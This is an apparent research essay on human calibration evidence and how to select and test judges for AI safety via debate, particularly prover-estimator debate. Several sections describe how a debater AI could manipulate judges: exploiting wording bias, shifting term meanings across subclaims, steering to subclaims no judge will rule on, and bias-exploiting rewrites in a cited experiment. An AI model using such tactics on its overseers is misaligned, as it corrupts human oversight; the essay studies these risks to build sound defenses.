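Suppose a rain forecaster with an excellent record has to judge whether a new medicine will pass its trials. Her knowledge of the weather won't help, but a general habit of moderating her confidence might. She has also learned to say 70% when she feels fairly sure of rain, because it then rains about seven times in ten. That habit will help with medicines only if she is also right about seven times in ten when she feels fairly sure about them, and her forecasting hasn't tested whether she is.

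### Experts on ordinary questions

The most direct evidence on weather forecasters comes from an unpublished 1985 study that Keren reports in his 1987 paper on bridge. He gave meteorologists general-knowledge questions and found them no better calibrated than students. If years of stating probabilities had taught them a general skill, they should have done better. The result fits Keren's view that people become calibrated on related items, but without a published account it is hard to say how large an advantage the study could have missed.

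Knowing a field may not improve calibration even within that field. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) tested the idea that experts recognise the limits of their knowledge better because they have thought more about their subject. As Lichtenstein and colleagues describe it, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 general ones. They got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on psychology.

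The equal scores keep the hard-easy effect from distorting the comparison. They also remove an expert's usual advantage of knowing more of the answers, so the result counts against the fairly narrow claim that training in a field gives people a better sense of what they don't know about it. Graduate students are also only partway to being experts.

Some knowledge does seem to be necessary for good calibration. The same review describes two tasks that were nearly impossible for the participants. In one, they guessed whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, and in the other they guessed from charts whether shares would be up or down three weeks later. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, and their confidence bore no relation to whether they were right. A little knowledge helped a lot in a third task, judging whether a European or an American had written a sample of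 handwriting. People who first studied ten correctly labelled samples got 71% right, while those who studied unlabelled samples got 51% right and were much less well calibrated.

People notice when questions are harder. Across 16 experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%. Average confidence rose and fell with it (a correlation of 0.91), but ranged only from 65% to 86%. Someone facing a question nobody knows much about will probably lower their confidence, but by less than they should.

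### What calibration researchers learned from their own findings

Calibration researchers know about overconfidence but haven't had years of feedback on their own probability estimates. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested eight such researchers, including themselves, on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. They compared the researchers with 12 untrained people and with 15 people who had completed Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's calibration training three months to a year earlier.

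| Measure | Untrained | Trained earlier | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration penalty (lower is better) | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Answers given 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Right when they said 100% | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence when accuracy rises by 10 points | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

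All eight researchers were underconfident, apparently because they tried so hard to avoid overconfidence, the error they studied, that they overcorrected. Their calibration penalty was about as large as the untrained group's. We don't know how they would have done before they began studying calibration, but Lichtenstein had earlier tested 19 employees of the institute where she worked, mostly similar people who knew nothing about calibration, and they were severely overconfident.

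The researchers' habit of moderating their confidence evidently carried over, since they had learned it from other people's errors and applied it to questions about cities and dates. It also greatly reduced the confident errors that a debater could exploit. Untrained people were wrong on about 15 of every 100 answers they called certain, compared with 3 or 4 in the other two groups.

The last row of the table shows the limits of that habit. A perfectly sensitive person would be 10 points more confident on questions where they were 10 points more accurate. The trained group was no more sensitive than people without training, so training had changed their overall confidence without helping them tell easy questions from hard ones. They had the best calibration of the three groups, but the test was about as hard as the last round of their training, and they got 67% right on both. Lichtenstein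 and Fischhoff admit that this may have been luck.

The estimated score at which a group would be neither overconfident nor underconfident was about 78% correct for the untrained people, 63% for the trained people and 58% for the researchers. Someone with the researchers' habits would therefore be well calibrated on very hard questions but too cautious on ordinary ones.

This may be why the benefit in their main training study carried over only modestly to some tasks and not at all to others. According to the study's abstract, about a third of the participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. Some people may not need feedback to become calibrated. If so, finding them could be easier than training the rest.

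A more specific habit, looking for reasons against an answer, might carry over better because people can do it on any subject. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suggested that people become overconfident by giving more weight to evidence for their chosen answer than to evidence against it. They had people write down the evidence before answering, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later called the results moderately successful. In a debate, the opposing system is supposed to supply the reasons against an answer, although it will choose the ones that help it win.

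### Superforecasters on other tasks

The best evidence that good judgement carries over comes from the forecasting tournaments run by IARPA. Each year, the organisers of the Good Judgment Project named the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters" and put them in teams. Superforecasters answered questions on too many topics to be specialists in most of them, yet in a 2016 comparison they were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts on the same questions.

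Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, asked whether superforecasters also did better on tasks unrelated to forecasting world events. They ran two online surveys, the first with 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the tournaments and 92 undergraduates, and the second with 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

In the second survey, participants solved five problems that required them to combine a base rate with new evidence. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. The table gives the share of each group whose answers were within one percentage point of the right one:

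| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cracked engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Jars of cookies | 55% | 28% | 28% |

These results bear on base-rate neglect, which Koehler and colleagues blame for much expert miscalibration. Even so, most superforecasters got the cancer problem wrong, and those who made mistakes were about as far off as other people who did. All three groups did best on the HIV problem, which gave the number of people out of 1,000 who tested positive, so the way the question was presented also mattered.

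In the first survey, participants played a doctor choosing between two tests for an invented disease. The more informative test was less likely to confirm the leading diagnosis. It was chosen by 77% of superforecasters, 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. Superforecasters also gave narrower ranges for what the phrase "almost certain" could mean, averaging 20 percentage points wide, compared with 28 for regular forecasters and 33 for undergraduates.

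Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into one score, which had a correlation with being a superforecaster of 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for the unreliability of such short tests raised these figures to 0.73 and 0.84, though the paper's discussion gives the second as 0.82. The corrected figures estimate the correlations for a perfectly reliable test, so the uncorrected ones are safer. The separate skills were only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.20 on average.

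None of these tasks measured calibration. A person can know how to combine a base rate with a test result and still be too sure of answers that depend on other kinds of knowledge. The comparison also can't show whether tournament experience produced the skills. The tournament had selected the superforecasters for accuracy, and they scored higher than the average forecaster on intelligence tests. At least some of them had also received training in probability, unlike the regular forecasters in the comparison. Still, the superforecasters never did clearly worse than the other groups, which they might have done if their skill were confined to politics.

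### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The studies above mostly used questions with known answers. When the answers are unknown, dependence between claims is a further problem. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers people who state probabilities for a set of interchangeable events and never learn the results. They can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

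For example, suppose a judge assesses 100 claims about whether a safety technique will work on larger AI models. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the technique scales well, in which case 90% of the claims will be true, and a 40% chance that it scales badly, in which case 40% will be. The right probability for each claim is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. But the number of true claims will almost certainly be close to 90 or close to 40, so she will look underconfident or badly overconfident even though her reasoning was sound.

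Outcome feedback would solve much of this problem. If she learned that only two of the first five claims were true, she should lower her probability for the next one from 70% to about 42%. Without results, she has no reason to change it. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That seems too strong, because training can at least remove errors that people make on every kind of question. But it cannot guarantee calibration on a group of claims that tend to be true or false together.

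People are sometimes well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. In a 1975 study by Fischhoff and Beyth, 150 Israeli university students put probabilities on 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as whether he would meet Mao at least once. The students had no experience with probabilities or expertise in foreign affairs, and the trips had few precedents. Their calibration curve was still close to perfect, except near 0% and 100% and for a dip at 70%. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain this result. The 1,921 answers concerned only 15 events, so the same students could have looked much worse if a few events had turned out differently.

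Researchers can also ask experts to predict experiments whose results are not yet public. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) used an online experiment in which people pressed two keys on a keyboard as often as they could, under 15 incentives. They asked 208 economists, psychologists and other researchers who study decisions to predict how hard people would work under each incentive. They also asked students and members of the public.

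The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts as a group predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts but were no better at ranking the incentives from weakest to strongest. Among the experts, citations, academic rank, field and experience with this kind of experiment were unrelated to accuracy. Measures of effort, confidence and ability shown in the forecasts themselves predicted accuracy better. The forecasts were single numbers rather than probabilities, so the study is better evidence of which experts are accurate than of which are calibrated.

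In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions in their fields. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings were a poor guide to how people actually did. Asking senior people whom they respect would probably be a poor way to choose a panel for the same reason.

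Checks that an examiner can make without knowing the answers may be more informative. One is whether a person gives the same probability to the same case twice. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 Swedish general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure in 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than 10 points in 38% of the repeated cases. If a doctor gives the same case 60% and then 85%, at least one of those estimates is poorly judged.

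The other check is whether a person's probabilities fit together, for example whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. According to Mellers and colleagues, weighting people's forecasts by such checks has made group averages more than 30% more accurate than simple averages. This evidence is about groups, and the snooker study found no link between how well an individual's probabilities fit together and that person's calibration.

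### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is the best-known method for testing experts before relying on them. Researchers have used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes and other risks for which there is little direct data. Experts estimate the quantities of interest and also answer about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the examiner knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

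The three figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Cooke measures the mismatch between these shares and the expert's results:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of true answers expected to fall in band i, and sᵢ is the share that fell there for the expert. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N test questions, it comes from comparing 2N·I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

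Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first has five true values in each of the two middle bands, which gives a mismatch of 0.105 and a calibration score of about 0.55. The second gives ranges that are too narrow, with three true values in each outer band and two in each middle band, so the mismatch is 0.75 and the score about 0.002. Overly narrow ranges are common. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that when people gave ranges that should miss only 2% of true values, 20% to 50% fell outside.

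An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also rewards narrow ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of several hundred, as in the example, while scores for narrowness usually differ much less, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

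The method may pick experts who were lucky on ten questions. This was hard to rule out at first because early checks scored the weighted group on the same questions used to set the weights. In a 2008 comment, Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and found no reliable advantage over a simple average. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against weighting, because an expert who did badly on the missing question gets extra weight when the group is scored on it.

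In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies conducted after 2006, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and scoring the group on the rest. The weighted group had a better combined score than the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

The gain came from more informative ranges, not better calibration. On questions that had not been used to set the weights, the weighted group's ranges were about twice as informative as the simple average's but somewhat less well calibrated. A simple average of many overconfident experts often gives wide ranges because the experts disagree, and wide ranges are more likely to contain the true value. Weighting gives narrower ranges, which are more precise but more likely to miss it.

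Experts do differ reliably in performance. In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi randomly shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel. If the differences between experts had been luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but the real panels had much clearer differences between the best and worst experts. Experts who do well on some questions therefore tend to do well on others in the same study, though this shows performance carrying over only within one field and usually one sitting.

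Experts are needed mainly where measurements don't exist, so nobody can check whether their calibration on test questions carries over to the quantities of interest. A volcanologist may give excellent ranges for past eruptions and poor ones for a volcano that has never erupted in recorded history. The cross-validation covers only the first kind of question. The tests are also short. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when the right figure is 35% and 80% when it is 70%, and found that this person could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time on a test of 100 questions. Test questions are therefore better for identifying very poor judges than for picking the best of several decent ones, which matters for anyone using them to select debate judges.

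### Events with few precedents

A forecasting tournament that began in 2022 gives a rare comparison of experts and generalists on events with few precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to predict developments in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts on questions whose answers had become known and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

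Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an AI system about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the results AI systems achieved on several standard tests. The experts did better on these questions, so knowing the field helped somewhat, and a good forecasting record in politics did not make up for not knowing it.

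These errors were in the same direction but not independent, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of independent errors would be. Someone who expected slower progress in AI would have been wrong about both the mathematics competition and the standard tests, much like the judge who misjudged whether a technique would scale. Hundreds of forecasts about AI in the same few years may amount to only a few independent tests of a forecaster's calibration.

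## Choosing judges for subclaims nobody has checked

Good calibration on one kind of question does not guarantee it on another, so anyone choosing a debate judge needs to know what the judge will have to do. In prover-estimator debate, the judge has a much smaller task than in the original debate proposal, but more depends on it.

### The judge's part in prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use two AI systems, a prover and an estimator. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator only assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then selects a subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim up in turn.

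An AI system therefore states the probabilities, and the person gives only a verdict. In the last round, the judge says whether the remaining subclaim is true. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, an online summary of the protocol by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), also has the judge check in each round whether the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims fit the one it gave the larger claim. The formal version uses a calculation for this check.

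The prover's reward in the last round is

reward = D × (V − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, and V is 1 if the judge says the subclaim is true and 0 if not. D is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it called it about right. The estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose the estimator puts 80% on a subclaim and the prover calls this too high. The prover gains 0.8 if the judge says the subclaim is false and loses 0.2 if the judge says it is true. If 80% of such subclaims are true but judges accept only 60% of them, the prover gains 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average by disputing a correct probability. The estimator can stop losing only by saying 60%, the share that judges accept, instead of the share that are true.

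The formula therefore implies that, among the subclaims provers choose to dispute, judges must accept the same share as are true. This is a form of calibration, but of all the judges' verdicts together rather than of one person's stated probabilities.

The last verdict also carries the largest rewards, by a margin that depends on ε, the size of error in the estimator's probabilities that the argument has to withstand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fully trained prover answers correctly more than 1 − 4ε of the time. A smaller ε therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but it also puts more weight on the judge's last verdict. With ε at 0.1, the prover is correct more than 60% of the time, and the last round counts 80 times as much as the one before it. With ε at 0.01, those figures rise to 96% and 800 times.

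### Errors that debate can absorb, and errors it cannot

The theorem defines a correct answer as one that follows from what the judge accepts, so the theorem does not cover mistaken verdicts. A judge who is consistently wrong changes which answers count as correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat unreliable judges separately, assuming that the prover can support each point with several pieces of evidence and that the judge's errors on different pieces are independent. Under these assumptions, fairly poor judges would be good enough. If a judge is right about each piece only two times in three, the majority verdict over 25 pieces will be wrong only about 4% of the time.

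If the errors have a common cause, more evidence does not help. A judge who trusts anything in official documentation will misjudge all 25 pieces of evidence if they all rest on the same faulty manual. Asking judges for more verdicts cannot establish that the pieces are independent. Someone has to know how they relate to each other, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge shown three pieces could say if they are independent. The judge who assessed 100 related claims about a safety technique in the previous section had this difficulty.

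Arguments also have to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimator's probabilities must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all twenty of its steps to be right is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 95% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 36%. Beth Barnes, who ran earlier debate experiments with people, pointed out in a comment on the post that this requirement rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

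Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, described how a prover could exploit a consistent human bias. For example, if judges tend to believe cheerfully worded subclaims and doubt gloomy ones, the prover can take advantage of this by choosing the tone of the subclaims it writes.

Suppose the estimator gives 60% to a claim that depends on two subclaims. The prover words both subclaims optimistically, and judges accept each 95% of the time, which implies that the claim is about 90% likely. If the estimator gives each subclaim 95%, it contradicts its own 60% and loses reward in that round. If it gives each 77%, which is consistent with 60%, it loses more in the last round, because judges accept the subclaim far more often than that. If the estimator had said 90% at the start, the prover could have chosen pessimistic wording, which judges accept only half the time. The estimator loses either way,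 even if it predicts the judges perfectly, because their verdicts imply different probabilities for the same claim depending on how the subclaims are worded.

Irving replied that systematic bias is a big issue. Debate is a quick substitute for having people judge every branch of an argument, and if people are biased, judging every branch would give wrong answers too. He hoped researchers could design protocols that withstand some kinds of bias.

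Buhl and colleagues break the requirement for good human input into two claims that an AI developer would have to defend. The first is that judges' systematic errors stay within some limit, and the second is that the errors of the AI model that imitates the judges in most debates do too. Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the limit needs to be. Where there are no known answers, they suggest checking whether people's judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, though this would miss biases nobody has thought of.

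They also describe an error that even a perfectly calibrated judge could not prevent. A prover might use the same term in different senses in different subclaims, so that every subclaim is true but the conclusion does not follow. A judge who sees only the last subclaim could not detect this.

### What happened when people judged AI debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. They judged claims about the disease from a set of 121, whose answers experts had checked against scientific papers. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds in which they read the AI systems' arguments and asked questions. In 448 sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers.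 In another 448, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for an answer that was right about half the time.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, in sessions with a single adviser. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with an adviser but only 8.6% of debates. In the debate sessions, their first verdicts were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the sceptics, so a sound general view of the subject barely helped with difficult specific claims.

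Judges were overconfident after both debates and sessions with an adviser, mostly when they stated confidence above 80%. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after adviser sessions. If the score treats confidence as the probability that the verdict was right, a judge who reported 70% after every debate would have scored about 0.21. After debates, then, overconfidence worsened the judges' score by more than their sense of which verdicts were safer improved it.

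Some judges reported confidence below 50% on a true-or-false question, where anyone who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one. They must have used the scale for something other than a probability, which distorts the low end of the calibration curve but does not explain the overconfidence at the top. The curve also pools all the judges, and each saw about nine debates, far too few to show who was well calibrated.

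In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people each took part in one session about a little-known scientific or technical topic, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers recruited non-experts and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, and the judges chose between them. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

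| Who gave the verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, asked afterwards about a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One judge, after talking to a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group of judges, by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A group of judges, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges who saw a debate started ten points below those who had an adviser and finished nine points above them, but with only about a hundred people in each group, a nine-point difference could be chance. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence is also small. If there were 72 groups in total, which fits the percentages, the advantage amounts to two groups before the debate and two after. Both kinds of voting reuse judgements from other parts of the experiment. Judges who discussed the debate with each other did not become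 more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The judges' confidence was somewhat informative. Among judges who saw a debate on the subtopic they were asked about, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85. The judges were still overconfident by at least ten points in those verdicts, but a researcher who trusted only the confident verdicts would have made fewer mistakes.

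Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether debaters can win by style. They had AI systems argue over which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of the 68 debates, they had the system rewrite one side's later speeches to exploit a human weakness, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by using people's tendency to cling to whatever they hear first. Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

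The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Each of the four techniques moved verdicts in that direction, by 7 to 11 points, but none of these effects was statistically clear on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way. Rewriting without this selection would probably have a smaller average effect, though training a debater would also select for whatever works.

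Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and part of the gap could come from how convincing the suspects were.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that was using the technique, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Both comparisons group judges after the fact, so the differences may reflect more careful readers doing better at everything.

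Of the three experiments, only the one by Rahman and colleagues measured calibration, and it did so for whole claims. Liu and colleagues recorded confidence on a seven-point scale, which does not correspond to particular probabilities. No debater in any of the experiments chose a subclaim for the judge to rule on. The experiments therefore did not measure how well calibrated people are on the questions they would be asked to judge under the theory.

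### Credentials, forecasting records and test questions

None of the three teams chose judges by their qualifications, their forecasting record or their results on test questions. Comparing these methods means reasoning from other fields. The table marks what researchers have tried with debate judges and what remains an inference:

| Proposal | In the three debate experiments | Closest evidence |
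|---|---|---|
| Choose judges by credentials | Not tried | Studies of doctors, officials and political experts |
| Choose judges by forecasting record | Not tried | Forecasting tournaments |
| Choose judges by test questions | Not tried | Expert panels that estimate risks |
| Correct judges' probabilities from test results | Not tried | Canadian intelligence forecasts |
| Rewrite subclaims to resemble settled cases | Not tried | Training forecasters to look up base rates |
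| Use only confident verdicts | Tried on existing answers | The experiment itself |
| Weight votes by confidence | Tried on existing answers | The experiment itself |
| Let debaters block some subclaims | Not tried | None, a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues |

Credentials are the easiest criterion to check but have the weakest evidence behind them. Tetlock's experts forecast no better inside their field than outside it, and physicians did not learn to use base rates from years of practice. Knowledge still matters, because a judge who cannot follow the last subclaim can only guess. But knowledge mostly improves discrimination, so a degree or senior post is better as a minimum requirement than as a reason to trust someone's 90% confidence.

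A forecasting record measures calibration directly, because it compares stated probabilities with results, and it can be long enough to do so precisely. If a calibrated forecaster has marked 200 events at 90%, the share that happened will usually be within about two percentage points of 90%. With 20 test questions, the margin is about seven points. However, the record comes from somewhat different questions and conditions than the judge will face. Tournament forecasters chose what to answer and could revise for months, and superforecasters with excellent records gave a 2% chance to an AI result that happened by the deadline.

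Test questions can closely resemble the subclaims, but there are never enough of them. Results from Cooke's method support using them, because weighting panel members by their performance on some test questions made the panel's answers to others in the same study more precise, though not better calibrated.

It is hard to find questions that have known answers but feel like open questions. An examiner could use finished experiments whose results are not yet public, or claims that a team has settled at great expense. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at UK AISI, suggested another source in the discussion of prover-estimator debate. Debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, and a judge who cannot see the proof would decide. The answer is certain, but the judge has to consider what a natural proof would look like, which is closer to research judgement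 than to looking something up.

A sensible procedure would use the three methods together. Credentials would exclude people who cannot follow the subject, a forecasting record would show how someone uses the probability scale, and test questions would show whether they use it the same way on this kind of claim. Nobody knows how much weight each method deserves, because finding out would require scoring how well the same people perform as debate judges.

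### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an examiner collects 20 test claims that a candidate judged with 90% confidence, and fails anyone who got 15 or fewer right. This rule fails about 4% of calibrated judges, but it also passes about 41% of overconfident judges whose true accuracy on such claims is 75%.

A stricter pass mark only exchanges one mistake for the other:

| The examiner fails anyone with | Calibrated judges who fail | Overconfident judges who pass |
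|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer right | 4% | 41% |
| 16 or fewer right | 13% | 23% |
| 17 or fewer right | 32% | 9% |

The panel's quality depends on who applied. If 30 of 100 candidates are calibrated and the other 70 are right only 75% of the time when they say 90%, the most lenient rule passes about 29 from each group. About half the panel would then be overconfident despite passing the test.

With 100 claims marked 90%, the examiner could fail anyone with 83 or fewer right and make each kind of mistake only about 2% of the time. But if candidates mark only one claim in five at 90%, getting 100 such answers takes 500 test questions. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so testing one judge on 500 real debates would take more than 90 hours. Even getting 20 answers at 90% would take about 18 hours.

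Near-certainty is even harder to test. An examiner needs about 300 answers that a judge was 99% sure of, all of them correct, to show with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate on such answers is at most 1%.

Choosing individual judges requires asking each one many questions, but a test for errors that a panel shares can ask each judge far fewer if many judges answer the same ones. If 30 judges answer the same 20 questions, the 600 answers show which questions most of the panel got wrong. Finding these shared errors matters more for debate than ranking the judges, because shared errors do not average out. The answers still cover only 20 questions, though, so they are weak evidence about questions in general.

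### Making better use of an imperfect judge

An examiner who knows that a judge is right 75% of the time when 90% confident can read that judge's 90% as 75%. Mandel and Barnes made a similar adjustment to the Canadian analysts' forecasts and cut the typical calibration gap by almost two-thirds, but extending this to debate judges is an inference. It would also change the protocol, in which judges answer only yes or no.

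Using the judge's corrected confidence as V in the reward formula could help. Suppose the estimator assigns a subclaim a 60% probability, the prover challenges this as too low, and the judge accepts the subclaim with 90% confidence. A yes verdict gives the prover a reward of 0.4. If V is instead the judge's confidence corrected to 75%, the reward is 0.15. The prover would receive the same reward on average if the truth of each subclaim were known, because it would gain 0.4 three times in four and lose 0.6 the rest of the time.

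If a judge has given only 20 answers at 90% confidence and 15 were right, the judge's true accuracy at that confidence could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The examiner should therefore lower the 90% only part of the way to the observed 75%. One method is to treat the judge's stated 90% as equivalent to some number of earlier results. If it counts as 18 right out of 20, adding the 15 right out of 20 gives 33 out of 40, or about 83%.

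The other problem, which also limits calibration feedback, is that the mixture of claims can change. Suppose the judge says 90% about two kinds of subclaim and is right on 95% of those about software documentation but only 55% of those about whether a safety technique will scale. A test with equal numbers of each would correct the 90% to 75%. If a prover then sends the judge only scaling claims, the corrected figure is still 20 points too high. Separate corrections for each kind of claim would fix this, but each would need a full set of test questions.

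Calibration feedback would let judges adjust their confidence themselves, but short courses of it mostly make them less sure of everything. If the examiner makes the correction instead, the judge's ranking of the claims at least stays the same.

Another approach is to keep the same judge and reword the subclaim. Few settled cases resemble a subclaim such as "this safety test will still work on a model a hundred times larger". A debater could rewrite it as "of the last 40 safety tests that worked on a small model, at least 36 also worked on one a hundred times larger". A person can look that up, and it gives the judge a base rate, which experts tend to neglect. It also brings the case closer to Keren's related items.

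Rewriting the claim shifts the uncertainty to whether the new test is like the other 40, which nobody has checked either. The debater also chooses which 40 tests to count, and could change the meaning of a term with each rewording, as Buhl and colleagues feared. The judge should therefore still see the original claim, along with a separate subclaim that the comparison is fair, which the opposing system could dispute. The idea that judges would be better calibrated on questions rewritten this way is an inference, mainly from forecasters who improved after learning to start from similar past events.

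A judge could also decline to answer. The closest test of this is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which discarded the less confident verdicts afterwards. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 cut the share that were wrong from 39% to 25%, but left only 27.6% of the debates with any verdict. The judges did not know that low confidence would remove their answer, and might have reported their confidence differently if they had.

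In prover-estimator debate, a judge's refusal to rule on a subclaim could count as zero for both sides. That would keep wild guesses out of training, but a prover with a false argument could then steer towards a subclaim that no judge will rule on and avoid losing the last round. A dishonest estimator would also benefit, because an honest prover relies on the last verdict to expose it.

Penalizing the prover slightly whenever the judge declines would discourage the first tactic, since the prover picks the subclaim. But it would also punish honest provers on subjects that really are uncertain, and it would do nothing about the estimator. Buhl and colleagues suggest that debaters could block subclaims on which people are likely to be wrong, but a dishonest debater would want to block the subclaims that expose it. Any such rule would need testing with debaters who are trying to abuse it.

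### When an opponent picks the questions

The main objection to any test of judges is that a debater picks the subclaims and, like a quiz writer, need not pick a representative sample.

Suppose a judge is calibrated at 95% confidence, so 95 of every 100 claims they rate 95% likely to be true are true. If a debater learns enough about the judge's habits to be ten times as likely to bring up each of the five false claims as each of the 95 true ones, the judge will see 50 false claims for every 95 true ones. The judge will then be right only about 66% of the time at 95% confidence, even though their judgment has not become any worse.

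Despite this objection, a test can exclude poor judges, though it cannot show that those who pass are safe to rely on. Someone who is badly overconfident on ordinary questions is unlikely to improve when an opponent chooses the questions.

The effect may also be smaller than the example suggests. The estimator has an incentive to learn which subclaims fool judges and set its probabilities accordingly, although Steiner's example shows that this is not always enough. In one limited test, tailoring arguments to a judge did no harm. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the profiles of human participants, and the judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they did not. The debaters had not been trained against the judges, and GPT-4o is a rough substitute for human judges, since without any profile it agreed with their verdicts on the same debates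 only 68% of the time.

The best answer to the objection is probably to test judges on subclaims produced by debaters trained to win. An examiner could have these debaters argue questions with known answers and record the subclaims on which the debates end. Those subclaims would come from the same process as the ones in real debates. Barnes wants such experiments to use well-informed, well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats an alternative by a statistically significant margin, because aiming for significance pushes researchers towards many short, shallow debates.

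This proposal is also an inference, and it has two gaps. Questions with known answers may lead to different subclaims than questions without them. Results may also go out of date, because a debater that keeps training keeps learning about its judges. Examiners would have to keep mixing questions with known answers into the real debates without telling the judges or the debaters which ones they are. Assigning judges at random would also make it harder for a debater to prepare for one person's weaknesses, but not for weaknesses that most people share.

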